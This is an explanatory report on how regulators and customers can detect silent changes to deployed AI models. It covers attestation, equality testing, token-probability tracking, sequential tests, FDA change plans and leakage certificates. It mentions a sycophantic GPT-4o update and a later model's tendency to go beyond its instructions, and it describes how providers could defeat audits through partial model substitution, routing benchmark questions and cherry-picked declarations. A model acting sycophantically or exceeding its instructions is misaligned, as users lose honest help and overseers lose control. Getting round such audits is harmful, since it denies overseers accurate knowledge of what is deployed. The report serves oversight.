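The filter that Jin and colleagues attested caught only 54% of the unsafe conversations in their test. Because its code was public, a dishonest developer could also practise getting around it. The researchers warn against advertising proof that a safeguard ran as proof of safety.

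Attestation that covered the system prompt could have exposed the edit to Grok's instructions, but it would not have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o, because OpenAI had approved that model. Anthropic's routing error sent requests to the wrong servers, but those servers may well have held the right weights, so attestation would have caught the error only if the hash covered each server's configuration and customers checked it on every reply. Attestation would also have missed the compiler bug, because the faulty software was the version the engineers had meant to install.

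Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a hash, to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. After the model answers, a separate program picks random steps of the computation and proves that each was correct, without revealing the weights. If a fraction *f* of the steps is wrong, the probability that *k* random checks all miss the wrong steps is (1 − *f*)^*k*. With half the steps wrong and 105 checks, this probability is negligible, even if the provider retries an enormous number of times.

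At that default setting, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as substituting a cheaper model, would invalidate far more than half of the computation. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of the computation takes about 6.6 times as many checks. The method is also far from ready for large services. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, although an ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about a hundredth of a second. Song excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee, so that gap remains under either approach.

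### Model equality testing

Customers don't have to wait for providers to adopt any of this. They can compare the service's replies with a reference and see whether both could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, several times each because replies vary, and computes a distance between the two sets:

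*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(reference, service)

Here *S* measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt as the average number of positions at which they have the same character. For example, suppose every reply is one letter, and the reference answers A or B equally often while the service always answers A. Two reference replies match half the time, two service replies always match, and one reply from each matches half the time, so *D* = 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. If the service also answered A or B equally often, *D* would be zero.

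Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester needs a threshold. The tester can set one by pooling all the replies, shuffling them into two random groups and recalculating *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes at the 5% significance level that the two sources differ. With about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test detected known alterations, such as storing the weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark, with a median success rate of 77.4%.

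In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) that served four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. They flagged 11 endpoints as different from those copies, and each audit cost less than a dollar. At the 1% significance level they used, they would expect about 0.3 false alarms among 31 unaltered endpoints, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as another company's model would have. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, though that result is more than two years old and may not apply to the service that agencies now use. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the work with any of the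 providers before publication.

For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, nobody outside the company has a reference copy. A tester can only compare today's replies with earlier ones from the same service, which may reveal a change but not whether the earlier model was the certified one. An assessor could fix this cheaply by saving a few thousand replies during the certification tests. Testers could then compare later replies with those from the version the assessor examined.

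Cai and colleagues looked for ways to defeat such tests. When the provider sent only 20% of requests to a compressed version of the model, the equality test did no better than chance. Trained text classifiers could not distinguish a model's writing from that of its compressed version, and asking the model its name failed when the provider used a system prompt to make it give a different one. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of resellers covering 16 models from ten families, addresses the problem of providers substituting another model for only some requests by estimating the share that goes to the substitute.

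Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a provider determined to cheat. This matters most for cut-price resellers. A provider with federal contracts has more to lose by cheating, so an unannounced update or a fault is more likely, and nobody is trying to disguise those.

### Cheaper tests for daily use

Some APIs return each token along with the probabilities of the few most likely candidates for it. These probabilities contain much more information than the token itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities. They fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because servers group requests differently from moment to moment, so the test compares averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of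 fine-tuning.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a version of the test that needs only the reply. They look for very short prompts for which the model gives two possible first tokens almost equal probability. With randomness set to its minimum, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A small change in the weights makes the model favor one of them, and the service starts returning that token every time. They found at least one usable prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

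The table compares these methods on sets of deliberately altered models. The score is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because it comes from the later study, which used a wider range of models and alterations.

| Method | What the API must return | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
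|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Token-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Undecided prompts | One token | 0.9 | $2.20 |

On real services, the probability method found 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints in a little over four months. None involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models with published weights, which customers might have expected to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The later method found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Most of these detections have no such confirmation,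 so the true rate of undisclosed changes is uncertain.

### False alarms from daily testing

A 5% chance of a false alarm is acceptable for a single audit, but an agency that tests at that level every day for a year will get about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05) from a service that never changes. Hourly testing would produce about 438. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after two weeks.

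The usual shortcuts reduce false alarms by making the test less sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change in their first study only when the signal exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations, and in their second only when a shift lasted at least four days. An agency could instead divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the year's tests and run each at the 0.014% level, but it would then need much larger samples to catch the same change.

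A better remedy is a sequential test, which a monitor may inspect as often as it likes without raising the overall false-alarm rate. One kind works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the agency approved its chatbot with a 1% failure rate and worries that the rate has doubled. It starts with an imaginary dollar. Each failure doubles the stake, because failures are twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the true rate is still 1%, the expected multiplier is exactly one:

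0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

No one can expect to profit from a fair bet. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20, however long the agency keeps betting. The agency can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for the entire period. If the monitored rate had already doubled when monitoring began, the stake reaches $20 after about 800 prompts on average.

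The simple version is slow to detect a change if the service runs normally for months first, because the stake shrinks to almost nothing and has to recover. The agency can avoid this by splitting the dollar into 365 equal parts and starting a new bet with one part each day. The combined bet is still fair, so the alarm stays at $20 and the false-alarm rate for the year stays at 5%. At 100 prompts a day, it would take roughly three weeks to detect a doubling that began mid-year.

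*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) demonstrates the difference by simulation. Under continuous monitoring, a conventional method's false-alarm rate quickly rose above the 10% target, while a betting method's stayed within it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied the idea to language models, and one use they intended was checking a model certified by a regulator. They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and scored the toxicity of the replies. Within 2,000 prompts, the test caught almost 80% of even the least altered versions of the Llama model, with false alarms below 5%. The test sends every prompt to both the approved and the current model, so it also depends on the provider keeping the approved one available.

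### A difference is not yet a harm

The tests that compare tokens are so sensitive that many of the real changes they detect will be unimportant. A provider that moves a model to new chips or updates its serving software may shift the probabilities without affecting any answer that matters. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify the cause of a change. They argue that providers should still disclose any change that affects outputs, because even otherwise harmless ones can spoil research that depends on repeatable results.

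Gao and colleagues tested how well their distance measure reflects quality, using programming problems that a computer can mark. Distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two sources. For instance, two versions can be far apart but equally bad if one writes faulty code and the other writes gibberish.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. A tester who sees no change in the first token's probabilities might conclude that the service is the same, although the provider has shortened its long answers at busy times or given the model a tool that deletes files. The behavioural test battery could catch such changes, but it costs far more to run. It makes sense to check the probabilities every hour and run the full battery after an alarm, as well as on a schedule in case the cheaper test misses a change.

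Richter and colleagues propose a test that can ignore small differences. It measures a chosen behaviour, and the tester sets in advance how much that behaviour may shift before the test raises an alarm. A regulator might allow no change in how often a model helps with weapons but a large change in its tone. The test gives only an overall result, so the tester needs further tests to find out which inputs an update affected.

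### Limits on outside testing

Some providers forbid the comparisons that people could use to check their claims. Cohere has the highest percentage score on the Silent Updates Scorecard, yet its terms bar customers from using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI, the host that discloses its numerical precision, also prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to develop competing products. Abraham and Bucknall count these rules as restrictions because a provider could plausibly apply them to benchmarking.

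That count is somewhat strict, since a university that checks whether a model has changed is not building a rival. But the university's lawyers may not want to risk the provider disagreeing. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. The GSA clause protects federal agencies that have it in their contracts from such terms. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed safe harbour is meant for academic researchers, who developed most of the tests described here and have no such protection.

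Providers can also make testing harder by technical means, sometimes for reasons unrelated to auditors. Several restricted access to token probabilities after researchers showed how to extract details of a model's design from them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which broke the one-token test there. Testers could still use the method by paying for the extra tokens, which would raise the cost of hourly checks from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. If a provider stopped returning probabilities altogether, the method would no longer work, and testers would have to use undecided prompts instead, which some services may not have.

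## Approving changes before they are made

Outside tests can reveal that a provider has changed a model, but only once people are using the new version. When medical device regulators review a device, they can also approve a limited set of changes that the manufacturer expects to make. The manufacturer can later make those changes without another review. This goes further than FedRAMP's advance notice, which announces a single change but does not approve it.

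The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such an agreement a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at a point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission when a device needs to change. That works for a hip implant, but not for software whose maker wants to retrain it on new scans every few months. The FDA proposed the plans in 2019 and finished its guidance on using them for AI devices in December 2024. The National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

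### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. In the first, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adding an input such as the patient's age. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. No change may take the device outside its intended use.

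The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and install the update. The manufacturer sets the pass mark for each change in advance. In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

If a change is on the list and passes its tests, the manufacturer records it and releases the update. If the change fails, the plan doesn't cover it, and the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Releasing the change anyway would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it. The manufacturer can't widen the plan on its own, because the FDA expects to review almost any change to the plan.

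The agency also guards against gradual drift between products. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version that the FDA originally cleared. The maker can use an updated version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

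### An update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve is a program that uses chest CT scans to help doctors decide whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares version 1 with version 2, which the manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed under that plan. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two models' results. If there is no lung capacity measurement, the device uses version 1.

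Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. The plan required the manufacturer to show with statistical confidence that neither figure had fallen by more than ten percentage points, which it did easily. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. The results are good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but only weak evidence that it is better.

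Ten points is a loose limit for a device that finds 41% of cases, since a drop of that size would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it now finds. The plan also required version 2 to meet the minimum scores set for the original device, and keeping that minimum fixed stops small permitted losses from adding up over successive versions. The researchers, some of whom work for IMVARIA, tested version 2 on the same patients the company had used to test version 1, which makes the comparison more precise. But if a company keeps using the same 300 people to decide which versions to release, it will gradually select versions that happen to suit those people.

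### How many manufacturers use the plans

Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to a count published in JAMA Health Forum and reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of those plans, the public documents covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be told about updates.

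*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a second, higher count, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, there would have been only 15 plans in late 2023 and all of 2025 combined, so the researchers probably identified devices or plans in different ways. On either count, most manufacturers did not use a plan.

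The JAMA researchers called this a missed opportunity and suspected unidentified barriers. One possible reason is that many manufacturers don't retrain their devices at all. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. The expense of re-approval may explain that figure, but a company also can't write a plan until it knows what it wants to change, and it has to know this while it is still trying to get its first version approved.

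### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Each system must pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment (European Union, 2024).

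The European Commission's *Recital 128* page defines learning here as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That sounds narrower than the FDA's plans, which also cover retraining by the manufacturer's engineers. But the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, so an engineer's planned update may also escape reassessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that Apple and Microsoft supported, takes this view of updates made under a pre-declared plan.

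*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give about planned changes. González and colleagues add that neither the American nor the European scheme defines what counts as better or worse performance. An update might improve diagnoses for most patients but worsen them for a few, and the manufacturer has to propose how to weigh the gains against the losses. Nobody yet knows how strictly European assessors will treat such proposals. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Act's duties for systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services now start on 2 December 2027.

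### Plans for a general-purpose model

Fibresolve gives one kind of answer about one disease, and doctors eventually establish the correct diagnosis for most patients. Its manufacturer can list the changes it wants and test all of them against the same records. A general-purpose model has no comparably short list of uses. CERRE points out that such a system generally has no initial conformity assessment either, so there is no assessed baseline to compare an update with.

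Side effects are a harder problem. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o in early 2025, it could have listed "train on users' ratings" as a modification and its usual release tests as the protocol. The sycophantic update would still have passed those tests. With a plan, the manufacturer chooses the tests months before it sees the update, so it is even less likely to think of the one that would catch the side effect.

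A plan makes more sense for a product with a narrow purpose, even if the product contains a general-purpose model. The benefits chatbot from the monitoring example could have a plan like this invented one.

| Planned change | Test before release | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Add new regulations to the search index each month | Questions on the new rules, plus a short version of the standard tests | Adding another agency's files |
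| Reword the system prompt to make replies clearer | The short version of the standard tests | Removing a safeguard or a limit on subject matter |
| Replace the model with the same developer's next snapshot | All 23,000 standard prompts, with no behaviour over its failure limit | Using another developer's model, or adding a tool |

The first two changes are specific enough for an FDA-style plan, but the third is not, because neither the agency nor the chatbot's provider can know in advance how the next snapshot will differ. A plan written for GPT-5.5 could hardly have described GPT-5.6's greater tendency to go beyond its instructions.

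A company might still be tempted to describe its planned changes vaguely, because if an assessor accepts "we will replace the underlying model with newer versions", almost any release becomes a planned change. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define their first assessment, since this determines who will have to reassess what later. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the definition of substantial modification vague and says the uncertainty is especially relevant to companies that build on general-purpose models.

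Even a well-planned change can disrupt products that the plan doesn't mention. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's alarm uses that score to set its sensitivity. The first vendor recalibrates its software under a pre-declared plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives scores in a different range from the one its maker tested, so it may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

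### Declaring where a model may change

A developer that can't list everything an update will do may still be able to say which inputs it should affect. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) turns this into a test. The developer declares a set of inputs, such as medical questions, on which the new model may behave differently. This set is called the declared change envelope. On all other inputs, the new model should make the same decisions as the old one.

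The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes down a rule that determines whether any given input belongs to the envelope, and publishes a hash of the rule.
2. It trains the update.
3. An auditor sends a random sample of real traffic to both the old model and the new one.
4. For each input outside the envelope, the auditor records whether the two models made different decisions.
5. The auditor issues a certificate once the evidence shows that such differences are rarer than an agreed tolerance.

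If *E* is the envelope, *d*₀(*x*) the old model's decision on input *x*, and *d*₁(*x*) the new model's decision, then

leakage = *P*( *d*₁(*x*) ≠ *d*₀(*x*) | *x* is not in *E* )

Leakage is the share of inputs outside the envelope on which the decision changes. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the auditor can use ordinary traffic without hiring people to label it.

Limiting total change would not work, because a useful update is supposed to change something. In one experiment, the envelope contained 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone made up 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would have broken a 2% limit on total change even without any leakage. Model equality testing has the same drawback, since it would flag every update that works.

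The hash stops the developer from fitting the envelope to the changes after seeing them. It does not prove that the developer published the hash before training, or that it published only one. A developer could prepare ten envelopes and later reveal the most flattering, so an assessor should register each hash on the day it arrives and keep count. The auditor must also report how much traffic the envelope contains, because an envelope that covers all possible inputs commits the developer to nothing but will always show zero leakage.

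### Why the auditor can watch the results

Repeatedly checking a conventional test produces false certificates, just as it produces false alarms in daily monitoring. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2% limit and recalculated a conventional 95% bound after every five samples. This procedure wrongly certified 33% of the updates.

Their own tests work like the imaginary bet on the benefits chatbot's failure rate, except that winning leads to a certificate instead of an alarm. The auditor bets a dollar against the claim that leakage is 2% or more, so the stake grows a little with each unchanged decision and shrinks with each changed one. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore stop and issue the certificate as soon as the stake reaches $20.

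The simplest bet puts the whole dollar on zero leakage. Each unchanged decision then multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, so it passes $20 after 149 in a row. But a single changed decision would lose everything. Usama and Qadir therefore put half the dollar on zero leakage and divide the rest equally among nine leakage rates from 0.2% to 1.8%. If no decision changes, this one-sided test issues a certificate after 172 samples. By then the half on zero leakage has grown to about $16, and the nine smaller bets are worth about $4 together.

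Their other method keeps a running upper limit on leakage, and the auditor doesn't have to choose a tolerance beforehand. After *n* samples with no change, the limit is the value of *p* that solves

(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The limit falls to 2% after 451 samples. The additional 279 samples are needed because the tolerance is left open, and a developer can avoid them by including the tolerance in the hash.

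Most updates will show some change. If the true leakage is 1% and the tolerance is 2%, the one-sided test needs a median of 1,070 samples and the running limit needs 2,340. An office with 500 conversations a week would need at least two weeks for the one-sided test, and longer if many of its questions fell inside the envelope. These guarantees also assume that the sample is random, that it resembles future traffic, and that the developer did not use it to train or choose the update.

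### How far narrow updates reached

Usama and Qadir then measured how much real updates leak. They tested open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. The model's decision was the option letter it gave the highest probability.

Three of their updates resemble requests a business might make. One trained the model on 2,000 medical exam questions, and another on 2,000 legal ones. The third, the policy update, taught the model a new rule for filing science and technology news under Business. They mainly used low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, a common method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives the results for two mid-sized models. The last column refers to anchoring, a change to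 the training method explained below.

| Model and update | Changed decisions that fell inside the envelope | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 7B, policy | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 8B, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 8B, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 8B, policy | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

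Across all the medical, legal and policy updates of this kind, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the envelope. In the first row, for example, 184 of every 1,000 questions were medical. The update changed the answers to 41 of these and to 81 of the 816 questions on other subjects. Some change is unavoidable, because grouping the same model's requests differently alters the rounding in its arithmetic, but this changed less than 1% of decisions on these two models.

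The policy update shows how such spillover can happen. The training questions always listed Business as option C and Science/Technology as option D. On unrelated questions, more than 80% of the changed answers moved to C, so the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, so the fixed order explained much of the leakage but not all of it.

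Accuracy scores would not have revealed the spillover from the other two updates. After the medical update to Qwen, 7.7% of its answers outside medicine switched between right and wrong, but these switches mostly cancelled out, so accuracy outside medicine rose by only 1.1 points.

The researchers also tried to predict which decisions outside the envelope would change. Using a model to rate how closely each question matched the update's stated purpose worked about as well as guessing. For the medical and legal updates, how close the old model had been to choosing another answer was a much better predictor. Even an accurate description of an update's subject may therefore give regulators almost no indication of its side effects. With the better predictions, a developer would still have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic to keep leakage to 5%.

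### Anchoring the new model to the old one

Anchoring reduces leakage during training. The developer collects prompts that need no labels and penalises the new model whenever its answer probabilities on them move away from the old model's:

training loss = task loss + *β* × average KL(old ‖ new)

The task loss measures how badly the model does what the update is meant to teach. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Divergence is the right quantity to penalize because, across 256 trained variants, those with the greatest divergence outside the envelope nearly always had the most leakage (a rank correlation of 0.94).

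All six medical, legal and policy updates in the table qualified for a certificate at 5% leakage with anchoring, after between 200 and 1,750 samples, and none qualified without it. The medical update to Llama needed a stronger penalty than the table shows, which reduced its leakage to 2.5%. The researchers then retrained all six updates and tested them on questions they had set aside, and all qualified again. Anchored updates to the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, also passed. The Mistral model family failed in most orderings of the test questions.

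Anchoring left the policy change intact but reduced how much Qwen learned about medicine. On the full set of medical questions, the ordinary update raised Qwen's score by 2.8 points, while the anchored updates raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. The anchor prompts also have to look like the traffic the developer wants to protect. Anchoring on general chat text barely reduced leakage on multiple-choice questions.

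A developer could avoid leakage altogether by keeping both models and sending only the inputs inside the envelope to the new one, much as Fibresolve falls back on version 1. When Usama and Qadir considered this, the model that sorted the questions identified only 63–77% of those that belonged in the envelope, and the update lost 10–25% of its intended effect. A provider that values stability may find that loss acceptable.

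Each of these updates taught a model one task with at most a few thousand examples. The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 was presumably far larger, and it was meant to improve the model in many areas. An accurate envelope for such a release might cover most of what people ask the model.

### No certificate for chat

The method needs a clear decision to compare. It still worked when the models wrote out their answers to the multiple-choice questions, but it failed on open-ended chat. The researchers gave the models 2,000 ordinary chat prompts and asked another model whether the old and new replies had substantially the same content. Regrouping the requests to an unchanged model altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's. A tiny rounding difference can change one word early in a reply, and every later word depends on it.

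By comparison, the ordinary updates changed 40–51% of replies and the anchored ones 23–40%. No update earned a certificate at a tolerance of 5% or 10%, and the unchanged models would not have earned one either. The exact figures depend on the judging model, whose error rate the researchers didn't measure, but it would have to be wrong very often for the true figures to be near 5%.

So the method can't yet handle updates like the sycophantic GPT-4o. An auditor could certify the parts of a chatbot's behaviour that are choices, such as whether the benefits chatbot tells a caseworker that a claimant qualifies. For the rest, the researchers suggest using serving software whose results don't depend on how it groups requests, or certifying how much an update changes beyond the background level. Neither would determine which differences in wording matter to a claimant.

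### Small changes over many updates

Suppose that each update has a certificate for 5% leakage. The second update may change a different 5% of decisions from the first, and the third a different 5% again. If the final model disagrees with the original on an input outside all the envelopes, at least one update must have changed that decision. The total drift there is therefore at most the sum of the individual leakages:

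drift after *T* updates ≤ leakage₁ + leakage₂ + … + leakage_*T*

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. At 5% each, five updates could add up to 25%. After 20 updates the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The sum of the limits certified for each update is a worst case, because later updates often change the same fragile decisions again or reverse earlier changes. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row. Without anchoring, drift reached 19.0% on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama. With anchoring, it was 4.3% and 5.8%, while the certified limits added up to 12.0% and 17.6%. Comparing the final model directly with the original gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%, which is another reason for the provider to keep the assessed version running.

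The envelopes also accumulate across updates. The four on Qwen together covered about 41% of the test traffic, and the drift limit applies only to the rest. Even if each envelope is modest and honest, after enough updates the developer will have reserved the right to change almost everything.

The auditor also needs fresh traffic for each update if the developer uses the results to decide what to release. Otherwise the next model depends on the test data, and the guarantee no longer holds.

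### Contained changes that do harm

A leakage certificate limits where decisions change, so a bad update can still stay entirely within its envelope. If a developer declares questions about housing benefit and the new model gets all of them wrong, none of those errors count as leakage. Three of the updates certified on the reserved questions did not measurably improve their intended subject.

Improvements outside the envelope also count as leakage. If the old benefits chatbot misreads a pension rule and a housing update happens to correct it, the correction is leakage, and anchoring would preserve the mistake. The FDA's approach handles such cases better because the manufacturer has to show that the device still performs well. A developer could combine the two approaches by testing performance inside the envelope and leakage outside it.

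An average can also hide an update's bad effects on one group. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen to accept 400 false facts. With anchoring, overall leakage was only 5.3%, but the update changed about nine in ten answers to questions about closely related subjects. The remedy is to declare important groups separately and test each one. If the benefits agency divided the 5% error rate among ten groups of claimants, the one-sided test would need at most 117 unchanged decisions per group to certify 5% leakage. For a group that accounts for one query in a thousand, the agency would have to wait for about 117,000 queries or write its own realistic test questions.
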